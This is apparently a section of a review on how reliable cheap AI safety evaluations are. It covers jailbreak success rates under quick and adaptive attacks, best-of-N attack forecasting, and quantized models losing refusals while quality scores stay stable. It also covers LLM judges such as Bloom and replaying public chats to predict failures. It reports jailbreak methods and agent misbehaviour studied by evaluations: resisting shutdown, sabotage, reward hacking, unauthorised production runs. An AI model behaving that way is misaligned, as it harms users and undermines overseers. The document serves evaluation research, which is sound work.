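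Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They could give only a lower bound for the two models that tied at zero. The tests used 1,000 random jailbreaks from a space of more than 100 million valid combinations. If these are treated as a simple random sample, finding no universal jailbreaks among them still allows up to 0.3% of the space to work, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The tests also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

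Random search, itself a cheap measure of what an expert could do, located the weak points but greatly understated how easily an expert could exploit them. Across ten combinations of model and field for Grok and Gemini, its average success rates correlated with the expert's (rho = 0.93). But 6.3% of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

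Timm and colleagues also used a quick test as a first screen, which is less risky. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests, and used all 72 only for those that passed again. The first screen is lenient because it requires 50% success, while the final standard is 75%. If the eight requests are like a random sample, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would fail this screen less than 3% of the time.

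### The same order with different gaps

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tests two attacks on three recent Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests for both. The first attack sends a single persuasive rewording of each request. The second, which takes much more compute, has an attacker model try many rewordings and develop those that come closest to working. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded under each attack.

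| Model | Single message, all requests | Adaptive search, all requests | Single message, child safety | Adaptive search, child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 2.9% | 18.6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Over all requests, the single message and the adaptive search put the models in the same order. With three models this would happen by chance one time in six, so it only mildly supports using the single message as a substitute. The single message worked seven times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, while the adaptive search worked less than twice as often. A buyer who relied on the single message would think Fable 5 far safer than it is under sustained attack.

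For child safety, the quick attack gets even the order of the models wrong. Fable 5.1 looks the worst of the three under the quick attack but the best under the adaptive search. Someone who used the quick result to choose a model for a children's service would rank the candidates almost backwards. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less certain. But a stronger attacker should have made Fable 5.1 look worse, so the difference in attackers doesn't easily explain its low rate under the adaptive search.

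Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from answering less often. Across the two attacks, it returned a non-empty response to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both. A quick test that mostly records refusals could therefore rank models by how often they answer, which matters to users but differs from how well they resist an attack once they reply.

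A quick test may be more dependable for finding the weakest models than the safest. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used a few requests to predict how 79 models would do on 2,622. They turned each new model's answers into lists of numbers, compared these with the answers of models they had already tested, and combined the resulting prediction with the new model's own success rate on the few requests. They measured how well this identified the most vulnerable quarter of models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.25 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The area was 0.84 with ten requests and 0.94 with fifty.

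That is a large saving for someone deciding which models need a defence first, but the result doesn't show that the method can identify the safest model. Helm and colleagues shortened the list of requests without strengthening the attack. Even the full measurement they predict uses one message per request, with no adaptive search.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Determined attackers can try thousands of times, and which of two models resists better can depend on the number of tries. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. On the first try, A fails ten times as often as B. After 100 tries per request, A still fails on 10% of requests, but B fails on about 63%.

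The overall success rate after repeated tries depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If a single try at a request succeeds with probability θ, at least one of N independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N, and the overall success rate is the average of this over all requests. Once N is large, nearly all further increase in the success rate comes from requests with a very small θ.

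Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly as a power of N, so that

unbroken after N tries ≈ unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α,

where the researcher estimates α from the successes on each request in the first n tries. If 30% of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 12% should survive 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested this with three attack methods on two models. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method of inserting each request's observed success rate into the formula was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request that survived 100 tries as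 unbreakable.

Their data also contain a real reversal in the ranking of two attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capitalisation did worse than a trained attack on the first try, overtook it by the fifteenth, and reached a 93% success rate after 1,000 tries, compared with 75% for the trained attack. An evaluator who compared the two on a single try would have picked the one that was weaker over many tries.

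Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improved such forecasts by giving more of the tries to the requests with the fewest successes so far, because results on easy requests are little help in predicting what happens after thousands of tries. They checked their predictions against 10,000 recorded tries per problem, so they couldn't verify success rates below about one in 10,000.

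Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can reach. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects a constant α and finds that the exponent rises as tries accumulate. When up to 100 rewordings per request were used to predict the result at 10,000, Biroli's alternative missed the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models, while Feng and colleagues' formula missed it by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Biroli also counts requests that never broke as at least as hard as the data imply, since leaving them out makes a model look easier to break. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests survived all 10,000 tries, and forecasts for those requests depend mainly on the assumed curve.

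All three forecasting methods assume that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. An attacker who learns from refusals violates that assumption, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against combining success rates from single attempts, repeated attempts and multi-turn conversations into one curve. A forecast also applies only to the attack that supplied its data. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and found that success rates varied greatly between attacks, even against the newer and stronger models, so a model could resist most attacks and still be highly vulnerable to a few.

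## Quality scores in place of safety tests after compression

The quick jailbreak tests at least measured the right behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. After compressing a model, developers often rely instead on scores for ordinary tasks, such as summarising a text, which involve no harmful requests.

The usual way to compress a model is *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Weights are normally 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command.

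Rounding introduces errors, so people check that the copy still works. A copy usually passes if its accuracy stays close to the original's, according to Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. The shortcut is to assume that such a copy also refuses harmful requests as the original did. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Quantization methods try to minimise reconstruction error, which is roughly how far the copy's calculations stray from the original's, and that error does not indicate whether the copy still refuses harmful requests.

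### Good scores with fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the shortcut on six open models from four families, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The compressed copies were in GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ format. GGUF is common on personal computers and has variants from about eight bits per weight (Q8_0) down to two or three (Q2_K). AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Of the 51 combinations of model and format, six served as baselines and the other 45 were compared with them.

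Each combination received 468 safety prompts and about 735 quality prompts, which covered tasks such as summarisation, coding and creative writing. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions designed to draw out falsehoods or social bias. BERTScore, one of the three main quality metrics, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

Kadadekar calls a copy a *hidden danger* if its quality rises or falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, with refusal rates 12 to 68 points below the baseline. The Q2_K copy of Mistral 7B narrowly missed it: its refusal rate fell by 11.36 points, but its BERTScore fell by 2.12. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies, although the study had only eleven of those.

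The worst case was the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Its BERTScore was 8.49 points higher than the original's, so it would have passed a quality check and might have ranked above the original. But its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68.18 points lower, so the original must have refused at least 68% of them and the copy at most 32%. A developer who ran safety tests only on copies with suspicious quality scores would not have tested this one.

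The 68-point figure apparently comes from keyword matching. When a language-model judge assessed the replies, the GPTQ copies' refusal rates changed by at most 51.36 points, which would still be a collapse. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items, and all ten copies kept their classification.

A more serious doubt concerns the baselines, which Banterhearts' *Quality-Safety Correlation Under Quantization* (2026), a technical report on the same 51 combinations, counts among the GGUF models. Those ran in a program called Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that could explain part of the fall in refusals, and perhaps the odd result that rounding improved a model's answers by 8 points. The three GGUF copies among the ten don't have this problem. Their refusal rates still fell by 11 to 14 points, so the shortcut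 fails there too, but less badly.

### Simpson's paradox

Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality metric and each safety metric separately for every model. For all 36 pairs of metrics, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, were positively correlated in three models and negatively correlated in the other three. With all 51 combinations pooled, Banterhearts reports a linear correlation of 0.13 and a rho of 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero.

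Both reports describe this as *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. An invented example with three copies each of two models shows a full reversal:

| Model | Quality of its three copies | Refusal rate of the same copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 65, 70 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| B | 80, 85, 90 | 90%, 85%, 80% |

Within each model, the correlation between quality and refusal is −1. Across all six copies it is +0.83, because model B is better than model A on both measures. A developer compressing a single model chooses among copies of that model, and the highest-quality copy would refuse least. A developer who saw only the pooled correlation would wrongly take that copy's high quality as a sign of safety.

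The real data show a looser version of the paradox, since the relationship between quality and refusal differs across models and the pooled correlation is close to zero. That pooled figure is equally compatible with quality being uninformative in every model and with it being a good guide to refusal in three models and a misleading one in the other three.

The changes of sign are weaker evidence than "all 36" suggests. Each model contributes only eight or nine combinations. If quality and safety were unrelated in every model, each sign would be a coin toss, and all six models would agree only

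2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

of the time. Chance alone would therefore split nearly every pairing. The splits do count against a strong positive relationship in all six models, which is what the shortcut needs, but they don't establish that the relationship is truly negative in any of them. Kadadekar also treats the dangerous copies as the decisive evidence and the correlations as a rough screen.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

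Quality scores did not identify the dangerous copies, but Kadadekar found that the wording of refusals was more useful. A safety-trained model tends to begin its refusals with the same few phrases. In copies that refused less, the remaining refusals were usually longer and had more varied openings.

The resulting screen uses four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the proportion of openings that are distinct, the entropy of the openings (how evenly they are spread), and the average length of a refusal. For each copy, it takes the size of the change in each feature from the baseline and rescales it so that the largest change in the study is 1 and the smallest is 0. The score is a weighted sum,

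score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄,

where φ is the rescaled change and each weight w is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with the loss of refusals. Copies that score 0.10 or more go on to the full safety tests. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. It scored 0.43.

The screen sent all ten dangerous copies to the safety tests and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. The table compares it with two of its features used alone and with a format-only rule, whose results follow from Kadadekar's counts.

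| What decides which copies get the safety tests | Dangerous copies tested (of 10) | Copies left untested (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| All four wording features | 10 | 23 |
| Proportion of distinct openings | 9 | 23 |
| Share of the most common opening | 7 | 23 |
| Format: every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K copy | 10 | 22 |

The format rule does almost exactly as well and requires no measurement. It benefits from hindsight, but so does the wording screen. Kadadekar calculated the screen's weights from the same 45 copies it then sorted. Recalculating them with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but the choice of features and the cutoff were already based on all the data. Even taken at face value, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen before using it on other models or formats.

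Still, the screen has an easier job than the quality scores had. A replacement for the safety tests must be right about every copy, including how much safety it has lost, while a screen that routes copies to those tests only has to keep dangerous ones out of the low-risk group. This advantage extends well beyond compression. Here the screen sent 22 copies on for testing, twelve of which were not among the ten. Using it as a screen meant running twelve extra tests, whereas using it as a replacement would have meant rejecting those twelve copies on their wording alone.

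Wording can change without any loss of safety. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines compression of a different part of the system, the cache that stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. With long prompts, keyword matching showed Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate falling from 98.0% to 80.5% after compression, but a trained classifier measured 99.0% before and 99.5% after. The two methods disagreed about 56 replies, and a human annotator sided with the classifier on 53 of them, so the model was still refusing, but in different words. In such a case, a screen based on wording could raise a false alarm, and a direct test would clear the model. The dangerous error is to miss a copy that refuses less often but words its remaining refusals as before.

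The screen saves little computing time in this study. The safety tests and the first judge took about 50 GPU-hours for all 51 combinations, or roughly an hour each, and the quality tests took about 40. Skipping 23 copies therefore saves at most a day of computing, and less in practice, because the screen itself needs the copy's replies to harmful requests. With so little to save, a developer should test every copy. Screening would save far more before a test like Beyer and colleagues' full attack, which takes six days per copy, so skipping 23 copies would save 138 days of computing. It is unknown whether drift in wording predicts vulnerability to that kind of attack.

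### Why studies of compression disagree

Other studies disagree about whether quantization harms safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every technique it covers made models less safe. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports that 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

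Kaya's experiments suggest why the results vary so much. One 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it was more cautious but no better at recognising harm. On a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, continuing harmful replies more often. Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors shifted the models in both directions, with an average effect near zero, whereas reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The change in refusals therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between copies even at the same number of bits.

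Quality checks are a poor way to detect this. When Kaya applied the rounding errors to Llama 3.2 3B at half their real size, the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Kaya's results also add to the doubt about the largest falls in Kadadekar's data, where the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell by more than 20 points under both AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya ran the original and the quantized copies in the same software. The AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy somewhat less often. The two studies also differed in their prompts and quantization details, so the software may not fully explain why their results differ.

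Even so, more than one study has found that quality can hold while refusals fall. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits. The compressed model lost less than 2% of its accuracy on each of three sets of medical questions, but the share of harmful medical requests it refused fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. For larger models, the evidence comes from cache compression. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no level of precision that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

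The quality score can also depend on how the researcher calculates it. Abbas and colleagues asked a 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B to choose between true and made-up answers. When they scored each answer separately by its probability, the copy's accuracy was 9.8 points higher than the original model's. When they listed the answers by letter and asked the copy to pick one, its accuracy was 13.6 points lower than the original's. The copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was also 18.5 points lower, and only the second scoring method would have alerted a researcher to the danger.

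Refusal rates have generally changed less in copies with 8-bit weights. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in refusals after correction for multiple tests, and the judged refusal rates of Kadadekar's Q8_0 copies moved by at most 2.6 points. Exceptions include the 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate on harmful requests Abbas and colleagues found to be about 12 points higher than the original's.

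## Language-model judges in place of human readers

A refusal is usually short and easy to recognise, but someone has to read the whole transcript to tell whether a model encouraged a user's delusions or sabotaged a long task. Developers increasingly leave that reading to a language-model judge. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, uses such a judge to measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular way. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe the tool and their check of its judge in *Bloom*.

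### How Bloom works and how Anthropic checked it

The user describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and can add example transcripts. Bloom then runs four stages:

1. *Understanding*: a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of what to measure.
2. *Ideation*: a model invents scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour.
3. *Rollout*: a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, while the model under test responds.
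4. *Judgment*: a judge reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main metric, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours. They used three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination, or 19,200 transcripts in total, which is far too many for a small team to read.

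To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judges. They report a correlation (rho) with the human scores of 0.856 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.747 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.468 for GPT-5 and 0.234 for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest. The check was worth doing, because a team that picked GPT-5 on its general reputation would have had a much worse judge. Gupta and colleagues think the Claude models did best partly because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. But they finished the instructions before labelling the 40 transcripts, so they did not tune the judge to the transcripts used to test it.

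Forty transcripts leave a fair amount of uncertainty. The usual approximation converts rho to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3). For a rho of 0.856 and 40 transcripts, z is 1.278, give or take 1.96 × 0.164. Converting both ends back gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.92.

The interval assumes a random sample, but Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which probably raises the correlation. Each of the 12 behaviours also has only about three transcripts on average, too few to show whether the judge is good at recognising sabotage in particular.

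When scores span a wide range, an overall rho like Bloom's can come largely from telling obvious cases apart. In a study from outside safety, *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three language-model judges scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. Their rho with human scores was 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the true matches, which people all scored high.

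### The same order with a different failure rate

Even a perfect rho would not show that the elicitation rate is right, because a judge could score every transcript two points lower than a human reader would. The table illustrates this with invented scores for ten transcripts from each of two models.

| Model and reader | Scores on ten transcripts | Share scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A, human | 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 60% |
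| A, judge | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 10% |
| B, human | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 40% |
| B, judge | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 40% |

The judge ranks the transcripts in the same order as the human reader, so rho is 1 for each model and for all twenty transcripts together. But model A's elicitation rate falls from 60% to 10%, because most of its bad transcripts are just above the threshold. Model B's rate doesn't change, because its bad transcripts are well above the threshold.

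The ranking of the models also reverses. A constant error cancels out when researchers compare average scores, but it may not cancel when they compare the share of scores above a threshold. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge doesn't reveal this error. Bloom's published error bars come from three runs with one judge, so they would be just as narrow if that judge consistently scored two points too low.

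### Agreement at the extremes

Anthropic anticipated part of this objection. Gupta and colleagues write that they care more about the judge's accuracy at the extremes than over the whole range because they use thresholds. They sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. Agreement by group is a much better test of the elicitation rate than rho is. The judge in the table would fail this test because it would put transcripts that humans scored 7 or 8 in the medium group. If most transcripts resemble model B's, a moderate shift in scores does little harm.

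The weakness is the small sample of 40 transcripts. The technical report presents the agreement in a flow diagram, and its text doesn't give the number of transcripts in each group. If the 40 were spread evenly over the ten scores, 16 would be in the high group. Agreement on all 16 would still be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%. The judge also scored a few transcripts low that a person scored high, or the reverse. Gupta and colleagues examined these and found only technical jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour. They found no systematic error, but so few cases were unlikely to reveal one.

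In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used parts of Bloom to build a benchmark of 904 scenarios and had people check 50 verdicts by its judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The judge had scored 12 of the 50 as clear passes, 8 as clear failures and 30 as borderline on a five-point safety scale. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at rho = 0.75. The human raters agreed closely with one another about the failures and much less about the borderline cases, which supports Anthropic's view that extreme cases are easier to judge.

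Only the 12 transcripts that the judge scored as clear passes could have included a dangerous one that it wrongly cleared. Even if people had agreed with all 12 verdicts, as many as 22% of the judge's clear passes overall could still be failures. The benchmark's own pass mark, 4, is in the borderline range. When Petrova and Burden sorted scores into pass, borderline and fail, people and the judge chose the same category 70% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher in ordinary use, because they deliberately included many borderline cases. The judge and the raters also rarely picked the same faults from the list for each scenario (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is complete agreement), so they may have given similar scores for different reasons.

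Anthropic's second piece of evidence does not use human labels. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to show one of ten quirks, such as flattering users, and ran Bloom on the altered and unaltered versions without showing the judge the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The rate of defending inanimate objects, for example, rose from almost zero in the unaltered version to about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

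This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can detect small ones, such as the difference in self-preferential bias (a model's tendency to favour itself when asked to judge neutrally) between Claude Opus 4.5, at 43%, and most of the GPT models, at 53% to 61%. It also doesn't show that the rates themselves are accurate, because a judge that scored everything two points too low could still separate 0% from 70%.

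### Judges that differ in severity

The two-point shift was hypothetical, but real judges differ by that much and more. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 judges on 2,904 trajectories, which are records of an AI agent's work. The researchers inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, and each judge scored the severity from 1 to 10. To produce the reference scores, several models were told what the inserted failure was, then scored and reviewed each trajectory. The study therefore measures how well the judges agree with other models, although the researchers refined the reference process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases.

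Some judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to score high, while the Claude models tended to score low. In one of Apollo Research's two examples, an agent told to fix a bug also ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Unauthorised production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
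|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, four of these seven judges would miss the production run, including Opus 4.8, which had the highest rho of all 16 judges, at 0.90. Adjusting the threshold would fix this for some judges but not for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which each gave the two cases the same score. Apollo Research chose the examples to illustrate disagreement, so they don't indicate how common disagreement is. The study also gives little evidence about the worst cases, since only 45 trajectories had a reference score of 10.

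The clearest measurement of severity comes from essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays that people had already marked out of 1,000. The judges' linear correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but one averaged 40 points below the human average and the other 189 points below.

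With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, going by human marks. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate this judge's average error and subtracted it from the judge's scores. Wrongful fails fell to 10% of the essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. A constant correction can't fix errors that vary between essays. Marking each essay several times doesn't remove the bias either.

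Severity can also change when a developer updates a model. Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Opus 4.6 marked them only 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. This matters for Bloom because the examples in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer version of the tool, use Opus 4.6 as the judge, and Opus 4.6 was not among the 11 judges that Anthropic compared with human labels. Checking a new judge on the same 40 transcripts would take little work, since people have already scored them. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions mark the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time.

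### Correcting a judge's failure rate

If a judge gives only a yes or no, a researcher can correct its failure rate with a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes from research on imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both from responses that people have also labelled.

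Correcting for the judge's errors can make a comparison worse if the judge is better at spotting one model's failures than another's. Suppose model C fails 20% of the time and the judge catches half of its failures, while model D fails 15% of the time and the judge catches 90%. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of each model's acceptable responses, it flags 14% of C's responses and about 18% of D's, so C wrongly appears safer. A researcher who corrects both rates as if the judge caught 70% of failures, the average for the two models, gets 13.8% for C and 19.6% for D, which widens the mistaken gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem when one set of human labels is used for several models. The remedy is to have people label some responses from each model.

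Correcting for a judge's errors is also difficult when failures are rare. If the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity near 95%, misestimating the specificity by one percentage point shifts the corrected failure rate by about 1.5 points. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses, that shift is about 15 times the true rate.

### Agreement on transcripts and on rankings

Because human labels are expensive, researchers often check judges against one another. How well the judges agree depends on what they are scoring. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had three judges score transcripts from Petri, a related auditing tool, for misbehaviour and for how realistic the scenario was. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha also falls if one judge is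 consistently harsher than the others. It was between 0.63 and 0.75 for three kinds of misbehaviour, but between −0.04 and 0.15 for realism.

Slater and colleagues attribute the low figures for realism to the narrow range of the scores. That probably explains most of the result, but perhaps not all of it. In the tests of reward hacking (here, making a project's checks pass without doing the work), the rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.27, 0.31 and 0.68, all higher than the alpha of 0.15, which suggests that the judges also differed in severity. The disagreement matters in practice because Gupta and colleagues suggest discarding transcripts that score 7 or more for unrealism before calculating the elicitation rate, and a different judge might discard different transcripts.

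Judges agree much more closely about which models are better than about single responses. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions. On single responses, alpha between pairs of its four judges was roughly 0.72 to 0.80. When the judges ranked 20 models on each behaviour, the main judge's ranking correlated with each of the others at a rho of at least 0.914. Each model's score averaged 500 responses, so many disagreements cancelled out, as in Han and Kim's experiment. Rankings also agreed closely in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks, where four judges ordered the models almost identically (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.984).

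Changing other parts of an evaluation can alter a ranking more than changing the judge does. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did, the resulting rankings of four Claude models on self-preferential bias agreed only weakly (W = 0.38), although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can make the same errors. In Apollo Research's data, Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's scores had a rho of 0.93 with each other, higher than any judge's scores had with the reference scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an example of a shared error, in which judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

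Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since it means that at least one judge is wrong or the question is unclear. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge validated on violent content may therefore be unreliable on financial advice.

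Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 responses, with about five people assessing each one. The main judge's alpha with the average human score was 0.58, while a single person's alpha with the average of the others was 0.32. On questions as subjective as these, one reader per transcript is too few to validate a judge.

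## Public conversations in place of private usage data

Even a perfect judge is only as useful as the transcripts it scores, and the most informative transcripts, people's everyday conversations with a deployed model, are private. A developer can sample them to find out how often its model fails, but outside researchers usually can't. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to publish, predicts how often recent models fail in real use. The measurement it would stand in for is the failure rate in ChatGPT itself, which only OpenAI can measure, and only after release.

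### Replaying old conversations with a new model

WildChat's creators collected its conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the transcripts. The old replies are no evidence about a new model, so Sheahan and Carroll replaced them. They took about 100,000 random conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had five models write a new one: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5 Thinking to check every new reply for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and eight were misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. For comparison, they estimated how often the same failures occurred in at least about 200,000 real conversations with each model.

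OpenAI calls this technique *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the company's private version, which replays recent ChatGPT conversations instead of public ones. Its main advantage is that models rarely recognize it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional safety and capability tests, the figure was about 99% or more.

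The real failure rates are estimates too. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of sharing data. The same kind of judge scored both the replayed and the real replies, so a failure it misses lowers both rates and never counts as a forecasting error.

### Results at each level

| What Sheahan and Carroll compared | Result |
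|---|---|
| Failure rates, all models and categories pooled | Pearson (linear) correlation of 0.65 |
| Order of the models within one category | Rho of 0.57, averaged over 18 categories |
| Size of the failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Wrong by roughly a factor of three on average |
| Six categories tied to agentic use | Errors about 37 times larger than in the other 13 |

The pooled correlation is the least informative of these. The rates span four orders of magnitude, and some failures are much more common than others in every model, so a forecast can do well just by separating common failures from rare ones. In the compression data, pooling hid the relationship within each model, and it has a similar effect here.

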